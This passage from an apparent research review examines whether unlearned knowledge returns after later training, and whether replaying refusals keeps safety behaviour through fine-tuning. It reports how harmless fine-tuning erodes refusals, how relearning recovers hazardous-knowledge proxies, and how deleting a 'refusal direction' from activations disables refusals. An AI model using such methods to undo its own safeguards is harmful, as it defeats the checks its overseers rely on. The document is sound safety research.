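| Distillation with SalUn | 2,480 at deletion | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Distillation with selective dampening | 2,480 at deletion | 30.9% | 32.8% |
| Weight protection with SCRUB | 2,480 at deletion | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| UniCLUN | 1,000 for replay, 2,480 at deletion | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| CLPU-DER++ | 600 for replay | 0% | 0% |
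| Their method | 2,480 at deletion | 0% | 0% |
| Their method, without pictures from the first two tasks | Only from the third task | 0% | 0% |

On average, learning two more tasks hardly changed accuracy on the deleted class, whether or not the method used replay. But the comparison is weak evidence about replay because the methods differ in many other ways. For example, CLPU-DER++ learns the class in a separate copy of the model, which requires knowing in advance what someone will ask to delete. The results also varied widely between runs.

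A longer test with 20 tasks and three deletions gave mixed results. With distillation and SalUn, accuracy on the second deleted class rose from 17.1% to 28.3% by the end. Accuracy on the first fell from 8.8% to 2.0%, and on the third from 28.5% to 12.1%. CLPU-DER++ kept accuracy on all three classes at zero. The method of Vahedifar and colleagues left only 3.1% accuracy on the third.

The method estimates how much each weight matters to the retained and to the deleted data. It freezes weights that matter mainly to the retained data and resets those that matter mainly to the deleted data. For weights that matter to both, it uses gradient ascent but leaves out the part of each step that would affect the retained data. Only 0.06% of the weights mattered mainly to the deleted data. Adding a third weight that only the forbidden input used made lasting suppression easy in the two-weight example,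 but such weights seem to be rare in these networks.

After this edit, the network trains on a sample of retained pictures to repair any damage. Vahedifar and colleagues also tested the edit and repair on subgroups within a class. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 broader ones, so an operator can delete apples, for instance, while oranges and pears keep the label "fruit and vegetables". The edit cut accuracy on the deleted subgroup from 75.4% to 34.7%, and the repair brought it back to 75.7%. The repair used the original network's outputs as targets, which might have passed on the deleted knowledge. But accuracy still returned to 71.9% when the targets came from a network that had never seen the subgroup, so the retained pictures with the same label must have caused much of the rise.

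Some of the recovery was ordinary generalisation. In a separate set of ten runs, the retrained reference model averaged 56.4% on the subgroup after all five tasks. The repaired network scored 78.8%, while a network that went through the edit without the repair scored only 29.5%. One round of practice on retained pictures apparently revived the subgroup, since learning the last two tasks did not do so by itself. That practice also raised overall accuracy from 80.2% to 83.9%, so the same training helped both the wanted and the unwanted knowledge. The reference model's scores varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points, that the exact gap between it and the repaired network is uncertain. The repair also happened only once, before the new tasks, so the result may not apply to replay spread through later training.

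A version of the repair anchored to the edited network ended at 41.7%, closer to the reference. This is consistent with the idea that replay should preserve the model as it was after unlearning, but Vahedifar and colleagues do not give the exact rule they used.

### Erased concepts in image generators

Image generators are closer in scale to language models, and developers often remove whole concepts from them, such as a celebrity's face. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that generates pictures from written prompts. In one test they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities. In another they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the erased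 person or object when a prompt asked for it.

| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
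| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Suriyakumar and colleagues could not retrain Stable Diffusion without the erased concepts. But pictures of other people could hardly have taught the model what Jennifer Aniston looks like, so the return of her face is good evidence that the model had kept it. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, only 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures started to bring them back.

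The first five methods in the table erase concepts by fine-tuning. UCE calculates a direct change to the weights that connect words to pictures, so that a celebrity's name leads to something more general, such as "a celebrity". MACE combines a calculated change with fine-tuning. UCE held up best even when the researchers later fine-tuned all the weights, perhaps because its change is specific to the name. This approach works less well for concepts that do not depend on particular words. When the researchers used UCE to try to remove violent, hateful and other unsafe content, the model still produced it for 64.9% of the test prompts, and for 67.0% after later fine-tuning.

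Erased objects could also appear when nobody asked for them. In one case, a model that had unlearned cars drew a car when asked for an airplane. A test that only uses the names of the erased concepts would miss this.

The researchers explain the returns with a simplified linear model, and argue that any overlap between the new training and the erased concept is enough to cause some return. This overlap is the same kind of quantity as the dot product between gradients. However, the guarantee depends on the smallest overlap in any direction of the new training, so there is no guarantee if even one direction is unrelated to the concept. It also assumes that unlearning removed the concept completely. In that case, when weights move back into the erased region, the image model could be learning something new, not necessarily the old face.

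### From pictures to text

Like a very atypical airplane, an invented author's name is something a model could not guess from the retained data. If language models behave like these classifiers, private details and obscure facts are the most likely to show a clear gap between an unlearned model and its reference. Unlearning tests that mix such items with widely known facts could hide the gap, as a random sample of airplanes did.

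The good results with whole classes may not carry over to language models. A classifier has a separate output for every class, and training on retained pictures keeps lowering the outputs for the deleted classes. A language model has no separate output for each fact, and the words in a forgotten answer also appear in retained text, so training has to keep them probable there.

Siddiqui and colleagues also went through the entire retain set ten times, whereas someone fine-tuning a language model would usually replay a small sample of its earlier data, which might cause less recovery. Replaying fresh documents, like the new web pages in Kotha and Liang's experiments, might also be safer than replaying the original ones, since unfamiliar pictures revived less of what the model had forgotten than familiar ones did. This advantage would disappear if the fresh documents contained the forgotten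 facts.

Weight distortion would be hard to use on a large language model. Noise strong enough to destroy the forgotten material would also damage other knowledge, and repairing that damage could require much of the original training data and computing power.

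## Experiments on unlearned knowledge returning in language models

To measure how much unlearned knowledge a model has kept, researchers need to test it on facts it could not have learned from the later training or inferred from general knowledge.

### Retraining on part of the forget set

Deeb and Roger built such a test in 2024, and later studies use it too. They chose facts that are independent of each other. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, does not help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. The researchers first make the model unlearn all the facts, then retrain it on a random subset and test it on the rest. If the model can recall the rest again, it must still have stored them, because the retraining data does not contain them.

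In their main experiments, Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B unlearn 785 facts from each dataset, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. Three datasets contained facts the model had learned in pretraining: dates of major twentieth-century events, exam questions on many subjects, and questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The fourth contained the birth years of invented people, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while retraining and testing used four-option multiple-choice questions, so the result did not depend on one wording.

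They measured the outcome on the 157 test facts with a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Retraining the original model as well is a useful control, because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a score without restoring any facts. The researchers tried gradient ascent with a retain term, representation misdirection and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with all three methods. Even when representation misdirection was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining recovered most of the dates.

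Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining can recover knowledge they knew to be hidden. They taught a model birth years while training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them while training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Retraining could still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, so a low recovery rate does not prove that the knowledge was removed.

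The main experiment gave different results for facts added by fine-tuning. Representation misdirection again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. That may be no better than guessing, since a model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which unlearning can reverse more easily than knowledge from pretraining. The result comes from only one dataset and was sensitive to its details. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer's question led the researchers to remove the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered it.

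Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on facts from pretraining. But fine-tuned facts are not always easy to remove. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the model also learned about invented authors through fine-tuning, and their names came back after unlearning. One possible reason is that the later training in that experiment used the same kind of question as the unlearning, whereas Deeb and Roger switched from sentences to multiple choice.

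This test shows how much knowledge survives unlearning, but it is less informative about ordinary replay because the retraining data came from the forget set, which an operator would normally keep out of replay. The result does matter if some forget-set documents are replayed by mistake, since they could bring back knowledge from other documents that the operator had successfully excluded.

### Loosely related text

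Later training can bring back forgotten facts without containing them. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hu, Fu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They then fine-tuned it on short descriptions of the characters, which included general facts such as Harry's date of birth. The model reproduced the passage, although the descriptions did not contain it.

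In a benchmark called BLUR, Hu, Kale and colleagues compared later training on text of high, medium and low relevance to the unlearned material. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, the high-relevance text described Harry himself, the medium-relevance text covered wizards and magic in general, and the low-relevance text was "Lorem ipsum" filler. The model recovered the most after training on the high-relevance text and the least after training on the filler, which seemed to suggest that a shared topic brings back unlearned knowledge.

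Yoon and colleagues found two problems with this comparison. Each model went through its text collection once, so models with larger collections received more weight updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. They repeated the comparison with the same number of updates for every collection, measured recovery after each update and reported the highest value. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even the filler restored about as much knowledge as the descriptions of Harry.

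Reporting the highest value also picks out lucky fluctuations, which raises the score of every collection, including the filler. But the same method was applied to every collection, and the original ranking no longer held.

### Shared topic or shared sentence form?

If topic matters less than it seemed, something else must explain why some harmless text is so effective. Yoon and colleagues suspected the form of the sentences. They measured how similar two sentences are by counting the fewest single-character changes that turn one into the other, $d(s_1,s_2)$, and dividing by the length of the longer one:

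$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Turning "cart" into "cat" takes one deletion, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. This is a crude measure of sentence form, but two grammar-based measures gave the same ranking in the main experiment.

That experiment used the invented authors and compared two sets of harmless questions for the later training. The first set shared the topic of the forgotten questions, asking for other details about the ten forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second set shared their sentence form, asking for the full names of retained authors, including the writer from Taipei. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.2349 for the first set and 0.4513 for the second.

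| Updates in later training | Forgotten names produced after training on the same authors | Forgotten names produced after training on retained authors' names |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The result is striking because the forgotten authors' names appeared in the questions about them but not in the questions about retained authors. Only ten authors had to be forgotten, so a difference of 10 points means little, but the gap between the two columns is much larger.

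The ranking was the same for all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored nothing, but training on questions about retained authors' names restored the forgotten names within a few updates. The pattern was the same for negative preference optimisation. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest but was more vulnerable than the other two, and training on retained authors' names restored the forgotten ones completely. Models trained instead to refuse or answer "I don't know" also suppressed the names early, but recovered almost all of them within a few updates.

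The pattern also held for a smaller model and for facts from pretraining. A version of Llama 2 that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia recovered strongly after training on similar questions about other stories, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", sometimes answering better than before the unlearning. Training on descriptions of Harry Potter had little effect, although they contained at least partial answers to five of the ten test questions.

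Training small adapters restored the names faster than training all the weights did. This could matter for operators, who often use adapters to save memory. But the adapter training used a learning rate 50 times higher. Adapters usually need a higher rate, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the method itself.

### What the unlearning had suppressed

The answer to a name question consists of a standard opening, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on each part and found that unlearning raised it much more on the opening than on the name. The opening is nearly the same in all the answers, so every forgotten example trains the model against it, while each name appears in only a few.

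To check this, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and had the unlearned model complete it. The model produced the right name about 90% of the time, without any further training. Unlearning had mainly stopped it from starting the answer. Practice on retained authors' names teaches the model to start such answers again, so it produces the forgotten names too. Consistent with this, the gradients of the forgotten questions overlapped much more with those of name questions about retained authors than with those of other questions about the same retained authors.

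As a remedy, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to be forgotten in many different ways before unlearning, so that the suppression would not fall mostly on a single pattern. The questions' average similarity to the retained name questions fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241. After 50 steps of unlearning with the new questions, training on retained authors' names no longer brought back any forgotten names, and neither did writing the opening of the answer for the model. Paraphrases from a smaller open model, Llama 3 8B, worked nearly as well.

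Paraphrasing also did less damage to the rest of the model. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct wording, the model's answers about retained authors scored 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions. This difference may partly explain why the names stayed hidden. The original unlearning had damaged the retained answers badly, so practice on them had much more to repair, as in the two-weight example.

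The test of the remedy was also somewhat one-sided, because the later training still used the old sentence form, which the paraphrased questions no longer shared. A harder test would use retained questions in the same varied forms as the paraphrases.

### Retraining on the exact retain set

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, used the whole retain set rather than a narrow selection like the questions about retained authors' names. They made three models unlearn 25 facts about each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The retain set ranged from closely related facts, such as the first flight of the Challenger shuttle, to general knowledge. The researchers then trained each model for ten passes through these same retained questions, with the ordinary loss.

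Peleg and colleagues compared five methods. GradDiff uses gradient ascent with a retain term, and NPO uses negative preference optimisation with a retain term. PDU treats the balance between forgetting and retaining as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to give a short refusal while keeping its output probabilities on retained questions close to their original values. JensUn++, their own method, uses a more natural refusal and also trains the model to stop and refuse when it has begun the correct answer.

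The table shows the share of the 100 forgotten facts that each model still revealed, before and after training on the retain set.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| GradDiff | 38% → 62% | 36% → 53% | 53% → 57% |
| NPO | 35% → 51% | 62% → 54% | 43% → 39% |
| PDU | 62% → 66% | 64% → 71% | 38% → 62% |
| JensUn | 8% → 18% | 20% → 45% | 4% → 20% |
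| JensUn++ | 8% → 11% | 0% → 23% | 10% → 12% |

The share rose in 13 of the 15 cases, and the average change across all 15 was a rise of about 11 points. In the other two cases, both with NPO, it fell by 8 and 4 points, which could be chance with only 100 facts. Practice on the retain set therefore tends to bring knowledge back, but much less of it than Deeb and Roger recovered by retraining on forgotten facts.

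All five methods used varied paraphrases of the forgotten questions during unlearning, so paraphrasing alone does not prevent recovery. JensUn++ may have done better on two of the models because it also suppresses answers that have already begun. This addresses the weakness that Yoon and colleagues exposed by writing the start of the answer themselves. The wording of the refusal also mattered. In a separate test on the Challenger disaster, JensUn++ models revealed 16% of the facts after retraining if their refusal began with "Unfortunately", but 48% without that word.

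Peleg and colleagues did not give the original models the same extra training and had no retrained reference model, so some of the increase could come from better guessing. Their scoring makes this more likely, because a fact counts as known if the model gives it in response to any of about 45 phrasings. A model with a 1% chance of guessing correctly each time would get at least one right in 36% of cases, if the attempts were independent. Some questions also had the topic itself as the answer, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A model that has just been trained on facts about Challenger might well guess the answer.

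Much of the retain set was also new to the models. The original Llama answered 44% of the set's training questions correctly, and the other two models answered fewer than half. JensUn and JensUn++ preserve the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes, so later training taught the models unlearned with these methods many answers for the first time. The experiment therefore partly tests new learning.

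On Llama, NPO and PDU provide a better test of pure repetition, because the models unlearned with these methods already answered about 94% of the retained questions correctly. The extra training still raised the share of revealed facts by 16 points with NPO and 4 points with PDU. The theorem about disuse does not rule this out, because a language model can answer correctly while its loss is still well above zero.

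### Text with no connection to the forgotten facts

Replay often includes general text that differs from the forgotten material in both topic and form. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models that had been made to unlearn material by changing their internal activations. Fine-tuning on a few examples related to the forgotten material restored it completely, but fine-tuning on unrelated examples did not.

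*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found a similar contrast with a secret the researchers had planted in a model and then suppressed. Training directly on the secret restored it within one to three steps, about as quickly as in a model without the suppression. After fifty steps of training that did not involve the secret, the model still gave it a probability of less than 0.3%.

Training on unrelated data sometimes does restore unlearned knowledge. A 2026 analysis fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about the biology they had unlearned. The version unlearned with representation misdirection improved from 28% to 70%, close to the original model's 73%, while a version trained to answer "I don't know" improved only from 35% to 40%. The result for representation misdirection seems to contradict *Beyond Forgetting*,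 which studied methods of the same kind, but *Beyond Forgetting* may have used too few unrelated examples to undo the change. Some forms of suppression may fail once the weights change enough, whatever the training data, which would also explain the effect of the "Lorem ipsum" text.

### Do recovery scores measure knowledge?

A higher score after later training can also mean that the model has become better at taking the test. One of the six versions of Llama had been unlearned using gradient ascent with a retain term, and mathematics training raised its score on the biology questions from 26% to 54%. But the training also raised its score on a general knowledge test from 25% to 55%. The unlearning had damaged the whole model, and the extra training repaired it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports another case in which fine-tuning partly repaired a collapsed model instead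 of restoring the targeted knowledge. Recovery experiments therefore also need to test the same model, before and after training, on material nobody tried to remove.

Even without such damage, choosing the right option may not reflect real knowledge. In the same analysis of the six Llama models, models explained their choices on questions whose answers had changed. Only 40% of one model's explanations and 47% of another's supported the correct answer. The rest contradicted it, did not support it or made no sense.

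This finding is weaker than it first appears. The 40% and 47% come from a different experiment, in which the analyst removed a pattern from the models' internal activations without any fine-tuning. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar result, but the person judging the explanations knew which model had written them. Even when the same models' answers had been right all along, only 60% to 63% of their explanations supported the answer, probably because unlearning had damaged their ability to explain anything about the subject. The comparison suggests that multiple-choice scores exaggerate recovery, but that a substantial part of it is real.

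The objection hardly applies to the invented authors, because the retrained reference model never produced their names. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can correct for guessing by subtracting the reference model's accuracy:

$$\text{Corrected recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{reference}}}$$

Each $A$ is the accuracy after the same later training. Suppose the unlearned model scores 80%, the original 90% and the reference 30%. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 89%, and the corrected rate 83%. If the unlearned model instead scored 32%, their rate would be 36% and the corrected rate 3%. The correction therefore makes little difference when most of the knowledge returns, as it did with the facts from pretraining, but a large difference when almost none does, as with the invented birth years.

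Methods are also hard to compare, because a model that forgets less at first has less to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares only models that have forgotten the same amount. Peleg and colleagues' results on Llama allow one such comparison, between JensUn and JensUn++. Both models revealed 8% of the facts before the extra training. Afterwards, the JensUn model revealed 18% and the JensUn++ model 11%. The PDU model rose by only 4 points, close to the 3-point rise for JensUn++, but it already revealed 62% of the facts before the extra training.

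A low score after later training can also be misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, three badly damaged versions of Llama 3.1 8B recovered at most about one percentage point, because the extra training did not repair them. Models unlearned with the methods that had seemed most successful before the extra training recovered the most afterwards.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) proposes a way to measure, without retraining a model, how accessible the forgotten knowledge still is inside it. Models with higher accessibility needed fewer training steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70, so the measure could help an operator decide which models to test more thoroughly. But it was almost useless for predicting which individual facts would return, and a low value did not guarantee that the knowledge was gone.

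### When replay of retained data is harmless, useless or harmful

In all the experiments on retained data, the later training used only that data, whereas replay normally mixes a smaller amount of it with a new task. None of the experiments compared the same new task with and without replay. They therefore show that training on retained data can bring back unlearned knowledge, but not whether replay would add to the recovery that a new task causes on its own.

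Replay is most likely to do harm when the replayed examples have the same form as the forgotten ones and unlearning has damaged the model's answers to the replayed examples. Similarly, deleted airplanes came back after practice on other airplanes. Filtering replay by topic would miss this danger, because it would remove the questions about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace and keep the one about the writer from Taipei. Removing every example with a similar form would be safer, but those examples often exercise the skills that unlearning has damaged and that replay is supposed to protect. Varying the wording during unlearning avoids some of this conflict.

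Replaying retained data can do little harm even when the forgotten facts are only suppressed, as with JensUn++ on Llama and Qwen. But with the same method on Ministral, 23% of the facts returned, so success with one model is a poor guide to another. Before using replay, an operator could run it on a copy of the model and then ask about the forgotten facts in many ways.

Almost no evidence supports replaying retained data as a way to keep unlearned knowledge suppressed. Only two of the 15 comparisons in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* showed less of the forgotten knowledge afterwards, and both differences were small. An operator may still want this kind of replay to preserve useful skills, but will need something else to keep the knowledge suppressed.

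## Experiments that replay refusals during fine-tuning

Replaying retained data does little to keep knowledge suppressed, so an operator would have to replay the examples that suppress it. The most direct evidence on this comes from studies of refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, and Bianchi and colleagues found that mixing in a small number of safety examples largely preserved the refusals. Later studies have looked at what those examples should contain, how many to use and how often the model then refuses harmless requests.

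### Three tasks in six orders

Developers often update a model more than once, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a series of updates in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders. They then gave each model 240 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers.

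Without replay, Mistral's average attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. Both rates ended higher in every task order, but the size of the increase varied widely, with Llama finishing anywhere from 19.6% to 52.1%. The rate was highest when the science questions came last. When they came first, they raised Llama's rate only to 10.4%, so training on other tasks beforehand seems to have made its refusals easier to undo. Training on code alone also raised both models' rates by about 20 points, so the damage did not depend on switching between tasks.

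For the replay runs, the researchers mixed the same 500 examples into the data for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. The examples came from a public dataset, and the researchers kept only requests that the original model handled correctly.

The loss has a separate term for each kind of replay:

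$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(\theta)$$

The supervised replay term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}$, is the ordinary loss on the answers in the replayed examples, so it trains the model to give those answers. The distillation term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$, is the squared difference between the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) and the original model's logits on the same text. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 turns each kind of replay off or on.

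The table shows the results after the third task, averaged over the three task orders in which the researchers tested every condition. They measured over-refusal with 250 harmless requests from XSTest and 500 harder ones from OR-Bench. The matched control had the same batches and number of updates as the replay runs but did not train on the replayed examples.

| Condition | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal, XSTest | Mistral: over-refusal, OR-Bench | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal, XSTest | Llama: over-refusal, OR-Bench |
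|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| No replay, matched control | 71.2% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 41.7% | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

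Both kinds of replay prevented the loss of refusals. Supervised replay nearly eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harder harmless requests, five times as many as before. Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior. Combining the two kinds of replay gave an average attack success rate over all six orders of 7.4% on Mistral and 1.1% on Llama.

Replay hardly affected performance on the new tasks. Mistral's average score for code stayed between 53 and 54 in all conditions, and the models forgot slightly less of the earlier tasks with replay. An operator who checked only these scores would not notice that the model had started to refuse many harmless requests.

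The difference between the two kinds of replay is unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared again when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three random seeds, and in a single run with Gemma 2 9B.

### Ideal answers and the model's own past outputs

The two kinds of replay use the same 500 examples. Supervised replay trains the model on answers that someone considers correct, while distillation trains it to behave as it did before, including any mistakes.

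When fine-tuning begins, the distillation term is zero because the model is still identical to the original. It has an effect only once the new task has changed the model's outputs. The supervised term is above zero from the start and can make the model refuse more than it originally did.

Distillation preserves the original model's behaviour, which explains most of the results in the table. Mistral originally complied with about half of the harmful requests, and it still did after distillation. Llama originally refused nearly all of them, so distillation gave almost the same protection as supervised replay. Distillation also preserved Llama's main fault, its tendency to refuse harmless requests. The original Llama refused 72.4% of the harder harmless requests, and fine-tuning without replay reduced this to 11.1%.

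Distillation is therefore closer to human rehearsal, which maintains something already learned. Supervised replay also gives the model further refusal training, so its lower attack success rate is not purely due to better retention. The comparison between distillation and the matched control is the cleanest evidence that rehearsal preserves suppression. Distillation kept the attack success rate about 25 points lower than the control on Mistral and 37 points lower on Llama.

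### Does replay preserve the original refusals?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also examined how the models represent refusal internally. At one layer of each model, they averaged the activations for 112 harmful requests and subtracted the average for 112 harmless ones. The result is called the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had previously found, in 13 open models, that deleting this direction from the activations nearly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. To delete it from an activation $x$, one subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along it:

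$$x' = x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Here $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1.

Replay does not seem to work by protecting this direction. On a scale where 1 means no change, Mistral's direction scored 0.718 after supervised replay and 0.737 after training without replay, yet the model trained with supervised replay complied with 1.0% of harmful requests and the one trained without replay complied with 69.6%. The direction changed least after distillation, scoring 0.976. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes keeping the internal structure of refusal stable during fine-tuning. The results for Mistral suggest that a stable refusal direction preserves the original model's behaviour, including its willingness to answer many harmful requests.

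The researchers then deleted each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of its refusals disappeared. On Llama, this removed 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after supervised replay. Supervised replay seems to have taught Llama to refuse in a way that no longer depended on this direction, and may have partly replaced the original refusals instead of maintaining them. The test used only 60 harmful requests. It also examined only one layer per model, so a different direction or layer might account for the remaining refusals.

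### Replaying refusals that the model wrote

Replaying refusals requires safety examples, but developers rarely publish the ones they used, even when they release a model's weights. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model write its own. They asked the model to repeat a request it had refused in one of 38 areas, such as terrorism or theft, and supplied the first few words of its reply. The model completed the reply by inventing a request. The researchers then gave the model this request in a new conversation and recorded its answer.

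A separate model checked the answers for harmful content. When it found any, the researchers told the original model that the request was harmful and asked it to refuse. They fine-tuned four models on five tasks, with these examples making up 10% of the training data. For comparison, they used examples from two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over four safety tests. The figures after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks.

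| Training | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.6% | 3.7% | 12.4% | 37.3% |
| No safety data | 1.0% | 6.3% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| Aegis | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| BeaverTails | 14.0% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| GR-SAP | 0.5% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 13.7% |

OLMo 2 was the only one of the four models whose original safety data was public. Replaying that data gave 0.6% harmful responses, about the same rate as replaying the generated examples.

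For Llama, replay worked well only when the harmful answers were revised. Replaying its answers unedited gave 5.9% harmful responses, barely better than using no safety data. Leaving out the harmful answers gave 5.0%, while turning them into refusals gave 0.6%. On OLMo 2, which rarely gave harmful answers in the first place, unedited answers worked almost as well as revised ones. As with distillation, replaying a model's own outputs is only as good as those outputs. Fang and colleagues aimed to take half of the replayed requests from those the model had originally answered harmfully, so some of the improvement may come from the extra emphasis on these requests.

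When the researchers raised the share of replayed safety data from 10% to 30%, Llama's harmful responses on one test rose from 0.9% to 8.1% after training on school mathematics. They suggest that too much added data introduces noise. They may instead have run out of difficult requests. At 30%, an equal split between difficult and easy requests would need more than 1,000 difficult ones, and harmful answers typically made up less than 10% of the generated data. Most of the additional examples may therefore have been easy ones.

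### When safety data makes a model less safe

Three of the four models ended up much less safe with BeaverTails than with no safety data, probably because many of its examples do not rehearse a refusal. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, divided safety examples into four types, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They added 50 examples of one type at a time to ordinary fine-tuning data. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most. BeaverTails also worked better at every sample size they tried after they used another model to rewrite its answers to harmful requests as refusals.

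The choice of refusals also mattered when there were only a few. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions. The attack success rate was about 58% without safety data, 38.7% with 100 random safety examples added, and 31.4% with 100 refusals spread evenly over different kinds of harm. With 1,000 examples the two methods were almost equal, at 7.1% and 6.3%, so an operator with plenty of good safety data has little to gain from careful selection.

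Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, suspected that the most useful examples are those the model would get wrong. They divided harmful requests into ones the model already refused and ones it answered, and gave every request the same one-sentence refusal as its correct response. Training on the requests it had answered led to a lower attack success rate on all three models they tested.

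Their selection method replaces this yes-or-no division with a score. It represents each request and answer $d$ by the model's activations $h(d)$ at the end of the answer, and compares these with the average activations for known refusals, $C_r$, and for known harmful answers, $C_c$:

$$s(d)=\cos\big(h(d),C_r\big)-\cos\big(h(d),C_c\big)$$

The cosine measures how closely two directions align. The method averages $s$ over all layers, then subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the safety dataset's answer. A large difference means the example would teach the model to refuse something it currently answers. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, a difference of 0.24.

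The difference can also be negative. In one BeaverTails example, someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food. The model refused, but the dataset's answer complied and scored 0.27 lower than the refusal. Replaying this example would train the model to comply with a request it had refused.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows the average attack success rates. The balanced refusals follow the method of Pham and colleagues.

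| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
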